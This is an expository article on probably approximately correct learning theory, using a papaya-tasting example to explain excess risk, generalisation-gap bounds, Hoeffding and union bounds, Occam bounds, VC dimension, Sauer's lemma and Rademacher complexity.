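# Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning bounds and guarantees on excess risk

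## What does a "probably approximately correct" guarantee say?

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical framework in statistical learning theory for studying how well a method that learns from examples will perform on new cases. A PAC guarantee relates the number of examples n to an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. Given n examples, the method will produce a rule whose error is within ε of a stated target, except with probability at most δ. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced the model in 1984, though much of the underlying mathematics is older and comes from probability theory.

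### The learning problem

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) starts with a newcomer to an island who wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. The newcomer buys n papayas, notes the colour and softness of each, and tastes them. Each papaya is an example, which consists of an input (colour and softness) and a label (tasty or not). A rule, or hypothesis, is a function that assigns a prediction to every possible input, including those the newcomer has never come across. The task is to use the n examples to pick a good rule.

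The meaning of "good" depends on the loss, a number that measures how bad a single prediction is. For yes/no questions, the usual loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a quantity, such as a baby's birth weight predicted from ultrasound measurements, a common loss is the squared difference between prediction and truth. The risk L(h) of a rule h is its expected loss on a new case, which in yes/no classification is its probability of error. The empirical risk L̂(h) is its average loss on the n examples. We can compute L̂(h) from the sample for any rule, but we can't compute L(h), because it depends on what papayas the island grows and in what proportions.

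The assumption that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) connects the two numbers. It means that every papaya, past or future, is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution. That distribution covers both how often each combination of colour and softness occurs and how often papayas with that combination taste good. The newcomer knows nothing about the distribution, and the theory doesn't restrict its shape. The i.i.d. assumption is strong, though, and real data often don't fully satisfy it.

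Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses a rule with the lowest empirical risk. It can fail badly if any rule is allowed. For example, one rule answers "tasty" for any papaya that exactly matches a tasty one in the sample, and "not tasty" for everything else. Its empirical risk is zero. But if half of the island's papayas are tasty and no new papaya exactly matches one in the sample, its true risk is one half, the same as guessing by coin toss.

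The standard remedy is to choose a hypothesis class, a set of permitted rules, before seeing any data, and to run ERM inside it. For papayas, the class might contain every rule of the form "tasty if the colour and softness fall within this rectangle". Choosing the class amounts to a guess about papayas, and some such guess is unavoidable. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a "no free lunch" theorem to this effect for yes/no problems. For any learning method and any sample size smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some rule makes no errors, yet the method has at least a 1 in 7 chance of returning a rule that errs on at least an eighth of cases.

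PAC learning has two settings. In the realizable setting, some rule in the class makes no errors, while in the agnostic setting there is no assumption about how good the best rule in the class is.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

The original definition covers the realizable setting, in which some rule in the hypothesis class makes no errors on the data distribution. The class is PAC learnable if there is a learning algorithm that, for every such distribution and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, returns a rule with risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ when given at least n(ε, δ) i.i.d. examples. The number n(ε, δ) may depend on ε and δ but not on the distribution.

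"Approximately correct" refers to the tolerance ε. Even a fairly drawn finite sample will miss some details of the world. If one papaya in a thousand belongs to an odd variety, a sample of 90 will contain none of them about nine times in ten, and no method can then learn that variety's taste from the sample. The tolerance ε allows for errors on cases that rare.

"Probably" refers to the probability 1 − δ, which is less than 1 because the sample may be unrepresentative. Suppose that 70% of the island's papayas taste good and the newcomer buys five. All five will taste bad about once in 400 such purchases, and ERM may then return the rule that no papaya tastes good, which is wrong 70% of the time. Larger samples make such accidents rarer but never impossible. The probability is over the random draw of the sample, with the distribution held fixed, and it describes the method before the data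 arrive. Sterkenburg cautions in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that drawing a conclusion about the one rule produced by a particular sample requires a further step of reasoning.

The sample complexity of the class, n(ε, δ), is the smallest number of examples that suffices to reach accuracy ε with failure probability at most δ.

The definition specifies the algorithm and the sample size before the distribution, so one algorithm and one sample size must work for every distribution. If the distribution came before the algorithm, the definition would be trivial to satisfy, because for each island there is an "algorithm" that ignores its data and returns the error-free rule for that island.

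Suppose instead that the algorithm were fixed first but the sample size could depend on the distribution. This weaker property is close to what statisticians call consistency. *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, by Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, points out that some quite simple methods have it. One predicts by a vote among the k most similar examples, with k chosen suitably. As data accumulate, its predictions approach the best possible ones, whatever the distribution. But the newcomer does not know the distribution, and so cannot work out from consistency alone whether 50 papayas are enough or 50 million. Any consistent method can also behave arbitrarily badly on a finite sample. The PAC definition requires a sample size that the learner can know in advance, and meeting that requirement means restricting the learner to a hypothesis class.

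### The smallest example: a threshold on a line

Suppose a papaya tastes good exactly when its softness is at least some unknown threshold θ. The class contains one rule for each possible threshold, so it is infinite. The setting is realizable because the rule with threshold θ makes no errors.

The learner sets its threshold at the softness of the hardest papaya in the sample that tasted good, and predicts that every papaya at least that soft will taste good. If none tasted good, it predicts "not tasty" for every papaya. Every tasty papaya in the sample has a softness of at least θ, so the learned threshold can be too high but never too low. The learned rule errs only on papayas whose softness falls between θ and the learned threshold, which it wrongly rejects. Its risk is the probability of drawing a papaya from that interval.

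Now mark off a strip that begins at θ and extends upwards just far enough to hold a probability of ε. If even one example lands in the strip, the learned threshold lies inside it too, and the risk is at most ε. For the risk to exceed ε, all n examples must miss the strip. Each of them misses it with probability 1 − ε, and the draws are independent, so

P[risk > ε] ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.05 and n = 90 the right-hand side is 0.0099. Ninety papayas therefore suffice for a rule that errs on at most 5% of future papayas, with a failure probability of at most 1%. Eighty-nine would fall just short of what this bound requires. (If papayas above θ make up less than 5% of the total, the strip does not exist, but then the risk cannot exceed 5% anyway.)

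The same sample size works for every distribution because the calculation does not depend on the distribution. The strip is narrow on an island where most papayas have a softness close to θ and wide on an island where such papayas are scarce, but it has the same probability on both, so an example is equally likely to fall in it.

Because 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), the bound implies that ln(1/δ)/ε examples are always enough. Halving the tolerance ε roughly doubles the sample. The bound is slightly smaller because this learner can err in only one direction. ERM allows any threshold between the softest papaya that tasted bad and the hardest that tasted good, so an arbitrary ERM learner can err in either direction. The proof then needs a strip on each side of θ, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David obtain ln(2/δ)/ε, or 106 examples for the same ε and δ.

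The same argument works with two features. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues use the concept of a man of "medium build", with a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". Their learner returns the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples. They place a strip of probability ε/4 along each inner edge of the true rectangle and show that the risk is below ε if every strip contains an example. The chance that at least one strip contains no example is at most four times the chance for a single strip, so (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 that is 480 examples, and again it makes no difference how height and weight are distributed or whether they are related.

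### Two guarantees that are easy to confuse

Few real problems are realizable. Two papayas of the same colour and softness can taste different, and then no rule based on those features is free of error. The agnostic definition keeps everything in the PAC definition except the error-free rule. It allows any distribution over inputs and labels together, and it asks that with probability at least 1 − δ

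L(ĥ) ≤ L* + ε,

where ĥ is the learned rule and L* is the lowest risk in the class. The difference L(ĥ) − L* is the excess risk. An agnostic guarantee is thus a bound on excess risk, a comparison between the learned rule and a best rule that nobody knows.

A second kind of statement often goes by the same name. It bounds the generalisation gap, the difference between a rule's risk and its empirical risk:

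L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + B,

where B depends on the sample size, on δ and on the class. Everything on the right-hand side is available once the sample is in. If the newcomer's rectangle misclassifies 12% of the papayas in the sample and B is 5 percentage points, the bound on its future error rate is 17%. Sterkenburg calls a result of this kind a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" bound, and uses the word reliability for the bound on excess risk.

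Neither bound implies the other. A learner that always predicts "not tasty" has a small gap, since the sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate of one fixed rule. But on an island where 70% of papayas taste good, it is wrong 70% of the time, and its excess risk is large if the class contains a decent rectangle. Conversely, a rule might fit a noisy sample perfectly and have a true risk of 21% when the best rule in the class has 20%. Its excess risk is then one percentage point and its gap is 21. A small excess risk also doesn't guarantee a low true risk, because if the class contains only one rule, the excess risk is zero however bad that rule is.

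The gap bound is useful for deciding whether to rely on a finished rule, because it puts a figure on the error rate, while the bound on excess risk is useful for deciding whether a method makes good use of its data. Sterkenburg argues that a user of ERM needs both, since the empirical risk will probably reveal whether the class was badly chosen. The gap and the excess risk are easy to confuse because both equal the risk in the realizable setting, where L* and the empirical risk of ERM are zero.

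For any one rule fixed in advance, most samples give an empirical risk close to the true risk. But the misleading samples differ from rule to rule, as Bousquet and colleagues explain, and the learner picks its rule after looking at the sample. The two risks can then be far apart, as the memorising rule for papayas shows. A gap bound for a learned rule therefore has to hold "with probability at least 1 − δ, for all rules in the class", which is much stronger than "for each rule, with probability at least 1 − δ".

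### Where the remaining error comes from

A bound on excess risk leaves open how good the best rule in the class is. The Bayes risk is the lowest risk that any rule whatever could have under the true distribution, inside the class or out of it. With it, the risk of the learned rule splits into three parts:

L(ĥ) = Bayes risk + [L* − Bayes risk] + [L(ĥ) − L*].

The first bracket is the approximation error, the price of confining the search to the class. The second is the estimation error, the price of having only a finite sample, and it is the same thing as the excess risk. Suppose that the best conceivable use of colour and softness would still be wrong on 5% of papayas, that the best rectangle is wrong on 9%, and that the learned rectangle is wrong on 12%. The approximation error is then 4 points and the estimation error 3. (Usage varies. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David count the Bayes risk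 as part of the approximation error.)

More data can reduce only the estimation error. A richer class may reduce the approximation error, but it gives ERM more ways to fit chance patterns in the sample, so the estimation error tends to grow. The Bayes risk doesn't depend on the class or the sample size, and reducing it would require other features, such as smell.

PAC theory concentrates on the estimation error because, as Bousquet and colleagues explain, its rate of decrease can be calculated without any assumption about the best possible rule. A learner can also try to drive the approximation error to zero by letting the class grow with the sample, but without such assumptions this may happen arbitrarily slowly. Informative bounds on the excess over the Bayes risk do exist, but they require assumptions about the data distribution that the basic theory avoids.

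### Origins

The gap bound and the PAC definition have separate histories. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) addresses a question in probability. By Bernoulli's theorem, the frequency of one event in repeated independent trials approaches its probability. Vapnik and Chervonenkis asked when this holds for a whole class of events simultaneously, and how large a sample must be for every frequency in the class to lie within ε of its probability, with probability at least 1 − η. If each event is "rule h makes an error", the frequencies are empirical risks and the probabilities are risks, so the result is a gap bound for all rules at once, with η in place of δ. They had the results in draft by July 1966 and announced them in 1968.

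Valiant (1984), a computer scientist, asked in *A Theory of the Learnable* which concepts a machine could learn without being explicitly programmed. The concepts were logical expressions over true/false variables. For a class of concepts to be learnable, Valiant required an algorithm that would probably return a close approximation to the target, whatever the distribution of examples. A single parameter set both the error and the chance of failure. The paper illustrates this with an urn containing S types of marbles in unknown proportions. If S = 10, roughly 2,900 random draws are enough to ensure, with more than 99% probability, that the types not yet drawn make up less than 1% of the urn.

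Valiant also required the algorithm to run in polynomial time, so its running time may grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem size and the precision required. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had no such condition. It is a severe one, because Valiant already gave cryptographic reasons to think that some easily computed concepts cannot be learned efficiently. Later authors usually treat the number of examples and the running time separately. Blumer and colleagues, for instance, first determine how many examples a class requires, then ask whether a computer could process them in reasonable time.

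The agnostic version came last. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David credit it to the computer scientist David Haussler, who in 1992 dropped the assumption of an error-free target rule and allowed arbitrary losses. Haussler drew on the work of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, so his definition combined the statistical and computational lines of research.

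## How is such a bound proved when the rules are finite in number?

When a hypothesis class contains finitely many rules, the gap bound and the bound on excess risk both follow from one inequality about averages. The inequality applies to a single rule fixed before the learner sees the sample. Adding up the failure probabilities for all the rules extends it to the whole class at once, including whichever rule the learner chooses.

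### One rule, fixed in advance

Suppose the newcomer finds a rule for papayas in an old guidebook and tests it on n papayas. The rule errs on each papaya with probability L(h), independently of the others, so its errors behave like heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that

P[ |L̂(h) − L(h)| > ε ] ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The inequality holds for any loss between 0 and 1, and its right-hand side doesn't depend on the rule or the distribution. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved on Hoeffding's results until 1995.

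For yes/no loss the proof is short. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, writes p for the rule's risk and asks how likely its empirical risk is to be q or lower, for some q below p. Let X be the number of errors and λ any positive number. Then X ≤ qn exactly when e^(−λX) ≥ e^(−λqn). By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. Here the mean of e^(−λX) is a product of n equal factors, pe^(−λ) + 1 − p, because the examples are independent. The value of λ that makes the result smallest gives

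P[ L̂(h) ≤ q ] ≤ e^(−n·kl(q,p)), where kl(q,p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The quantity kl(q,p) measures how different a coin with bias q is from a coin with bias p. It is at least 2(p − q)², and substituting 2(p − q)² for it gives a bound of e^(−2nε²) on the probability that the empirical risk is too low by ε or more. The same argument covers empirical risks that are too high, and adding the two bounds gives the factor 2.

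To turn the inequality into a margin of error, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|L̂(h) − L(h)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 percentage points. If the guidebook rule misclassifies 12% of the 10,000 papayas, its true risk lies between 10.6% and 13.4%, unless the sample is unrepresentative, which happens at most 5% of the time. Halving the margin requires four times as many papayas.

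### Why the inequality fails for the rule that fits best

Now suppose there are 1,000 rules, each of which labels every papaya by tossing a fair coin, so each has a true error of 50%. The newcomer tests all of them on the same 100 papayas and keeps the one with the fewest errors. A typical rule will make about 50 errors, but the best will make only about 34, because there are 1,000 rules and each has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of making 34 or fewer.

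Hoeffding's inequality covers only rules that don't depend on the sample, so it doesn't apply to the rule that empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks. For 100 examples and δ = 0.05, its margin is 13.6 points, and applying it to the winning rule would give a false upper bound of 47.6% on the true error. Each rule can fall outside the margin on up to 5% of samples, and on an average sample about three of the 1,000 rules do so by making 36 errors or fewer. ERM picks its rule from among these.

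Abu-Mostafa uses coins to make the same point in a lecture. A fair coin has about a 0.1% chance of showing ten heads in ten tosses, but among 1,000 fair coins the chance that at least one does so is over 60%. Ten heads from one of the 1,000 is therefore little reason to think that coin is biased.

The effect grows with the number of rules available. If the learner may use any rule, ERM can return one that memorises the sample.

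### Adding up the failure probabilities

The fix is to require a margin that holds for all the rules simultaneously. Suppose the class contains |H| rules. A sample is misleading for a rule if the rule's empirical risk on that sample differs from its true risk by more than ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of drawing a misleading sample for any given rule is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound, and it needs no assumption about how the events are related. It follows that

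P[ some rule in the class has |L̂(h) − L(h)| > ε ] ≤ 2|H|e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class has an empirical risk within this ε of its true risk. This is uniform convergence with an explicit margin, and it holds for whichever rule the learner chooses. For the 1,000 coin-tossing rules and 100 papayas, ε is 23 percentage points, so the rule that made 34 errors has a true risk of at most 57%, which is correct but not very informative.

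With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 2.3 points for 1,000 rules, compared with 1.4 for one rule. The number of rules enters the margin only through its logarithm, so the margin grows slowly, to 3.0 points for a million rules and 3.5 for a billion. But if there are 30,000 possible inputs, the class of all yes/no rules has 2^30,000 members and the margin is 102 points. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning true but uninformative, since no rule can err more than 100% of the time.

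The union bound counts a sample twice if it is misleading for two rules, so it can give a larger margin than necessary. If the 1,000 rules were all copies of one rule, for example, the 1.4-point margin would still be correct and the larger one unnecessary. In the worst case, though, the bound is nearly tight. Langford constructs a problem in which each rule predicts from its own yes/no feature, and each feature disagrees with the label independently of the others. For a version of the bound that uses exact coin-tossing probabilities, the rule with the fewest errors then violates the bound with probability at least δ − δ². For δ = 0.05 that is at least 4.75%, when the theorem permits 5%. Any substantial improvement therefore has to use further information about the rules or the problem.

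### From the gap to the excess risk

Let ĥ be the rule that ERM returns and h* a best rule in the class, so that L(h*) = L*. If every rule's empirical risk is within ε of its true risk, then

L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + ε (the margin covers ĥ)

≤ L̂(h*) + ε (no rule has a lower empirical risk than ĥ)

≤ L(h*) + 2ε (the margin covers h* too).

The excess risk is at most 2ε, which is 4.6 percentage points for 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples. All three lines rely on the same event, so the failure probability stays at δ. The factor 2 covers the case in which the sample underestimates the risk of the chosen rule by ε and overestimates the risk of the best rule by ε.

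That is a little too cautious. Although h* is unknown, it depends only on the distribution, not on the sample, so the one-rule margin is enough for it. If half of δ goes to h* and half to a one-sided bound for the whole class, the excess risk is at most 2.3 + 1.4, or about 3.7 points.

Setting 2ε equal to a target excess risk t and solving for the sample size shows that 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/t² examples are enough to bring the excess risk down to t. Any finite class is therefore learnable in the agnostic sense. For 1,000 rules, δ = 0.05 and a target of one percentage point, the formula gives about 212,000 papayas.

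### Rules that make no errors

Far fewer examples are enough when the chosen rule fits the sample perfectly. Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in *Occam's Razor*, a chapter of their textbook on learning theory, call a rule bad if its risk exceeds ε. A bad rule gets all n examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, the same expression as in the threshold example, and this is at most e^(−εn). There are no more than |H| bad rules, so by the union bound the probability that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule with no errors on the sample has

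L(h) ≤ ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

For 1,000 rules, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.1 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the general margin. Guaranteeing a risk of at most one percentage point takes 991 examples instead of 212,000. The bound holds for any rule that makes no errors on the sample, even outside the realizable setting. In the realizable setting, ERM always finds such a rule.

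Even a very large class of rules can be learned from relatively few examples in this way. Suppose the newcomer records 20 yes/no features of each papaya (spotted or not, heavy or not) and considers every rule of the form "tasty if these features are present and those are absent". Each feature can be required, forbidden or ignored, so there are 3^20 rules, or about 3.5 billion. About 2,500 papayas are enough for a risk of at most 1%.

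Risks near zero are easier to certify because the empirical risk fluctuates less from sample to sample. For a rule with risk p, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 10,000 examples, this is 0.5 percentage points at a risk of 50%, so rules with risks of 50% and 51% are only two standard deviations apart, and a sample can easily put them in the wrong order. At a risk of 0.1%, it is about 0.03 points. The probability that a rule with a risk of 1% makes no mistakes on 10,000 examples is about 2 in 10^44. Hoeffding's inequality does not account for these differences in variance and gives every rule the same margin, which is wide enough for a risk of 50%.

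Between a perfect fit and a coin toss the margin changes gradually. Among the approximations that Langford lists is a bound for one rule whose margin shrinks with the empirical risk:

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( 2L̂(h) ln(1/δ) / n ) + 2 ln(1/δ) / n.

Replacing ln(1/δ) with ln|H| + ln(1/δ) makes the bound hold for every rule in the class at once. If the best of the 1,000 rules errs on 1% of the 10,000 examples, the margin is about 0.6 percentage points.

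### Dividing δ unequally

The union bound requires only that the failure probabilities of the rules add up to δ. So far each rule has had an equal share, δ/|H|. The learner can instead assign every rule a weight w(h), with weights that sum to at most one, and allow rule h a failure probability of δw(h). The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all rules at once,

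L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( (ln(1/w(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

Equal weights of 1/|H| bring back the term ln|H|. Unequal weights give some rules a tighter bound at the expense of others.

One way to obtain weights is to write every rule down in a fixed code in which no rule's description is the beginning of another's. A rule whose description has b bits receives the weight 2^(−b). These weights sum to at most one because 2^(−b) is the probability that a series of fair coin tosses spells out that description, and no series can spell out two. The margin becomes

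√( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no features. Eleven bits are enough to identify a feature and whether it must be present or absent, and one more bit indicates whether another feature follows. A rule that uses three features then takes 36 bits, and with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 its margin is 3.7 percentage points. The margin is 11.2 points for a rule with 30 features and 64.5 points for a rule with all 1,000. With equal weights, every rule of this kind would have the same margin, 23.5 points. Model selection methods use penalties of this sort to balance fit against length.

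The weights must be fixed before the learner sees the sample. Otherwise the learner could give all the weight to whichever rule fitted best, which would treat a chosen rule as if it had been fixed in advance. Weights based on a good guess about which rule the learner will choose make the bound tighter, and a poor guess makes it looser but not false. In Langford's weather example, the rule "it never rains" is wrong on 38 of 100 days. If these are fresh test data, Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.1 puts the rule's true risk between 26% and 50%. If they are training data and the rule had a weight of 0.1 beforehand, the interval is 22% to 54%.

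Computer scientists first used the link between short descriptions and reliable predictions in the realizable setting. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved in *Occam's razor* (1987) that a class is efficiently learnable in Valiant's sense if a fast algorithm can find, for any sample, a nearly shortest rule that fits it. Kearns and Vazirani explain how short the rule must be for the argument to work. If its description takes B bits, there are at most 2^B candidate rules and the risk is at most (B ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. This bound tends to zero if B grows more slowly than n, for example like √n. A rule that stores the sample in a table needs at least one bit per example, so B is at least n and the bound never drops below ln 2, or about 69%. Even with the exact expression (1 − ε)ⁿ in place of e^(−εn), the bound stays above 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

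A partial converse also holds. If a class is PAC learnable, and a rule patched with a list of exceptions is still in the class, then some algorithm finds short rules that fit the data. Board and Pitt proved this in 1990, according to Keinath-Esmail's *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023). In Board and Pitt's version the length of the rule could depend on δ, and Keinath-Esmail removes that dependence.

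The proof of the weighted bound does not require the favoured rules to be simple; it works with any weights that sum to at most one. Langford puts the word "prior" in quotation marks because the weights need not express anyone's beliefs. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi numbers all possible rules and admits only those whose number has the form m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than n. For n = 10,000 there are 1,229 such rules, and most of them are enormously long programs. If one of them fits all 10,000 examples, its risk is at most 0.1%, about the same as if the candidates were 1,000 short rules. The bound is tight because there are few candidates, so it is debatable whether it supports a preference for simple rules.

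The learner can also spread weights over an infinite list of rules, such as all computer programs, as long as the weights sum to at most one. This doesn't work for the thresholds on a line, because there are too many points on a line to list. However the learner assigns the weights, only a listable set of thresholds can get positive weight, and the margin for every other threshold is infinite. Yet 90 papayas were enough to learn a threshold, so counting rules one by one must overstate how much choice the learner has.

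## How can a bound cover infinitely many rules?

Suppose the newcomer plots each papaya by colour and softness, draws a straight line, and predicts that the papayas on one side taste good. Such rules are called half-planes. Like thresholds, they are too numerous to list, so the weighted union bound cannot give every one a finite margin.

On any given sample, however, most of these rules duplicate the predictions of others. If the newcomer tilts the line slightly without crossing any of the plotted points, the predictions on the sample and the empirical risk stay the same. A labeling of the sample assigns "tasty" or "not tasty" to each papaya in it. Ten thousand papayas have 2^10,000 possible labelings, and half-planes can produce only about 100 million of them. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore counted labelings instead of rules.

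Making this rigorous takes some work. Replacing |H| with 100 million in the formula for finite classes would give a margin of 3.3 percentage points for δ = 0.05, but the derivation doesn't allow the substitution, because two lines that agree on the whole sample can still have different true risks and the list of possible labelings changes with the sample.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class shatters a set of inputs if its rules can label the set in every possible way. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d is the size of the largest set the class shatters. If the class shatters arbitrarily large sets, d is infinite.

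Thresholds on softness have d = 1 because a threshold can accept or reject any single papaya, but no threshold accepts the harder of two papayas and rejects the softer one.

Half-planes have d = 3. If three points form a triangle, a line can cut off any one corner from the other two, or leave all three on the same side, so half-planes produce all eight labelings. One shattered set of three is enough, so it doesn't matter that three points in a row can't be shattered, because no line separates the middle one from both ends. No set of four points can be shattered. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, or on its edge, any half-plane that contains the three corners also contains that point. Otherwise the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, and no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, because the diagonals cross.

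Bousquet and colleagues note that with k features instead of two, the corresponding rules have d = k + 1. This equals their number of adjustable parameters, but for other classes d can be much smaller. If we write a threshold as the sum of ten adjustable numbers, the class has ten parameters and d is still 1.

d can also be much larger than the number of parameters. For example, a rule with a single parameter α can predict "tasty" if sin(αx) is positive, where x is some measurement. To label the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 as tasty, not tasty and tasty, we can set α = 101π, since sin(10.1π) is positive, sin(1.01π) is negative and sin(0.101π) is positive. In general, we can start with α = π and add 10^i × π for each input 10^(−i) that should be labeled "not tasty". The curve then oscillates fast enough to match any labeling of any number of such inputs, so d is infinite.

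### How fast the number of labelings grows

The growth function m(n) is the largest number of labelings that the class can produce on any n inputs. As long as n is at most d, m(n) = 2^n. Beyond d it grows far more slowly:

m(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d),

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. For n ≥ d the sum is at most (en/d)^d. Most authors call this Sauer's lemma, after the mathematician Norbert Sauer, who published it in 1972, as did Saharon Shelah. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had already proved a slightly weaker version, with the power d + 1 in place of d.

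| Papayas | All labelings | Half-planes | Sauer's lemma, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 92 | 176 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 9,902 | 166,751 |
| 20,000 | a number with 6,021 digits | about 400 million | about 1.3 trillion |

The proof is by induction and starts by setting aside the last of the n papayas. Each labeling of the other n − 1 extends to the full set in one or two ways, depending on whether the class can give the last papaya both labels. The number of labelings of all n is therefore the number of labelings of the n − 1 plus the number of those that extend in two ways. By induction, there are at most as many labelings of the n − 1 as there are ways to choose up to d papayas from them. The labelings that extend in two ways cannot shatter a set of d papayas, because adding the last papaya would then give a shattered set of d + 1. So, again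 by induction, there are at most as many of these as there are ways to choose up to d − 1 papayas from the n − 1. The two bounds add up to the number of ways to choose up to d papayas from all n, because any such choice either leaves out the last papaya or includes it.

The growth function is therefore either 2^n for every n or no larger than a fixed power of n. It can't be something in between, such as 2^√n. This matters because the probability that a single rule has a misleading sample shrinks exponentially with n, which is fast enough to offset a growth function bounded by a fixed power of n but not one equal to 2^n.

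### The proof: an imaginary second sample

A sample is bad if some rule in the class has an empirical risk more than ε away from its true risk. Vapnik and Chervonenkis bound the probability of a bad sample in four steps.

1. *Replace the true risk.* Imagine a second sample of n papayas, drawn independently from the same island. Nobody has to collect it. If the first sample is bad, pick a rule h whose empirical risk is off by more than ε. The second sample is independent of that choice, so h behaves on it like a rule fixed in advance. By Chebyshev's inequality, the second empirical risk lies within ε/2 of L(h) with probability at least one half, provided n ≥ 2/ε². The two empirical risks of h then differ by more than ε/2. So the probability of a bad sample is at most twice the probability that, for some rule, the two samples disagree by more than ε/2. The unknown true risk has dropped out.

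2. *Swap at random.* All 2n papayas come from the same distribution, so it makes no difference which of them belong to which sample. Pair the first papaya of one sample with the first of the other, the second with the second, and so on, then toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap them. (Vapnik and Chervonenkis used all possible reshufflings. Swapping in pairs is the later version that Bousquet and colleagues use.) Now hold the 2n papayas fixed and look at one rule. Each pair contributes either nothing to the difference in errors, if the rule is right on both papayas or wrong on both, or +1 or −1 with equal probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, the two empirical risks differ by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−nε²/8).

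3. *Apply the union bound to labelings.* With the 2n papayas fixed, two rules that label them identically make the same errors, however the coins fall. The union bound therefore needs one term for each labeling, and there are at most m(2n) labelings.

4. *Collect the factors.* Including the factor of 2 from the first step,

P[ some rule in the class has |L̂(h) − L(h)| > ε ] ≤ 4 m(2n) e^(−nε²/8).

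This is uniform convergence for an infinite class. Sauer's lemma turns it into a bound that depends only on n, ε and d. For half-planes with n = 10,000, m(20,000) is at most 1.3 trillion. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ = 0.05 gives ε = 0.161, or about 16 percentage points. For at least 95% of samples, any line that misclassifies 12% of the 10,000 papayas has a true error rate of at most about 28%. To reduce the margin to 5 points, the newcomer would need about 128,000 papayas.

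### Why the bound is so loose

A 16-point margin is discouraging for a line learned from 10,000 examples, and a cruder argument gives a smaller one. A computer that stores a half-plane as three 64-bit numbers can represent at most 2^192 half-planes, so the bound for finite classes gives a margin of 8.3 points.

Much of the slack comes from the exponent, which is nε²/8 here, sixteen times smaller than the 2nε² in Hoeffding's inequality for a single fixed rule. One factor of four comes from comparing two samples, which replaces ε with ε/2. The other comes from the difference between two errors, which ranges from −1 to 1, twice the range of a single error. With the single-rule exponent and the same count of labelings, the margin would be 4.0 points.

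Sauer's lemma also overcounts, allowing 1.3 trillion labelings when half-planes can produce about 400 million. Using the exact figure only lowers the margin to 13.9 points, though. The union bound treats every labeling as a separate risk, although two lines that disagree on one papaya in 20,000 are almost always misleading on the same samples. More refined proofs group similar labelings, first coarsely and then increasingly finely. Bousquet and colleagues explain that this technique, called chaining, removes a factor of ln n and leaves a margin of order √(d/n).

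The rest of the slack comes from the bound's generality. The bound holds for every distribution, including the least favourable, and for every rule in the class, including rules no sensible learner would choose. The growth function is also a maximum over all possible sets of papayas, while the newcomer has only one set.

### Fitting random labels

Rademacher complexity, named after the mathematician Hans Rademacher, measures the richness of a class using the sample actually drawn. To calculate it, we keep the n papayas but replace each label with the result of a fair coin toss. We then find the rule in the class that fits these random labels best and subtract the share it gets wrong from the share it gets right. The average of this difference over many rounds of coin tossing is the Rademacher complexity R̂ of the class on that sample. It is 0 for a class with one rule, since a fixed rule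 gets half of the random labels right on average, and 1 for a class that shatters the sample.

According to Bousquet and colleagues, with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in the class satisfies

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + R̂ + √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ).

The random labels play the same role as the coin tosses in the symmetrisation proof. Those tosses decided whether to swap two papayas, which flipped the sign of their contribution, whereas the random labels set the sign directly. The proof here also uses McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality from averages to any quantity that barely changes when one example changes. Replacing one papaya out of 10,000 hardly affects R̂, so the complexity on one sample is a good estimate of the average complexity over all samples.

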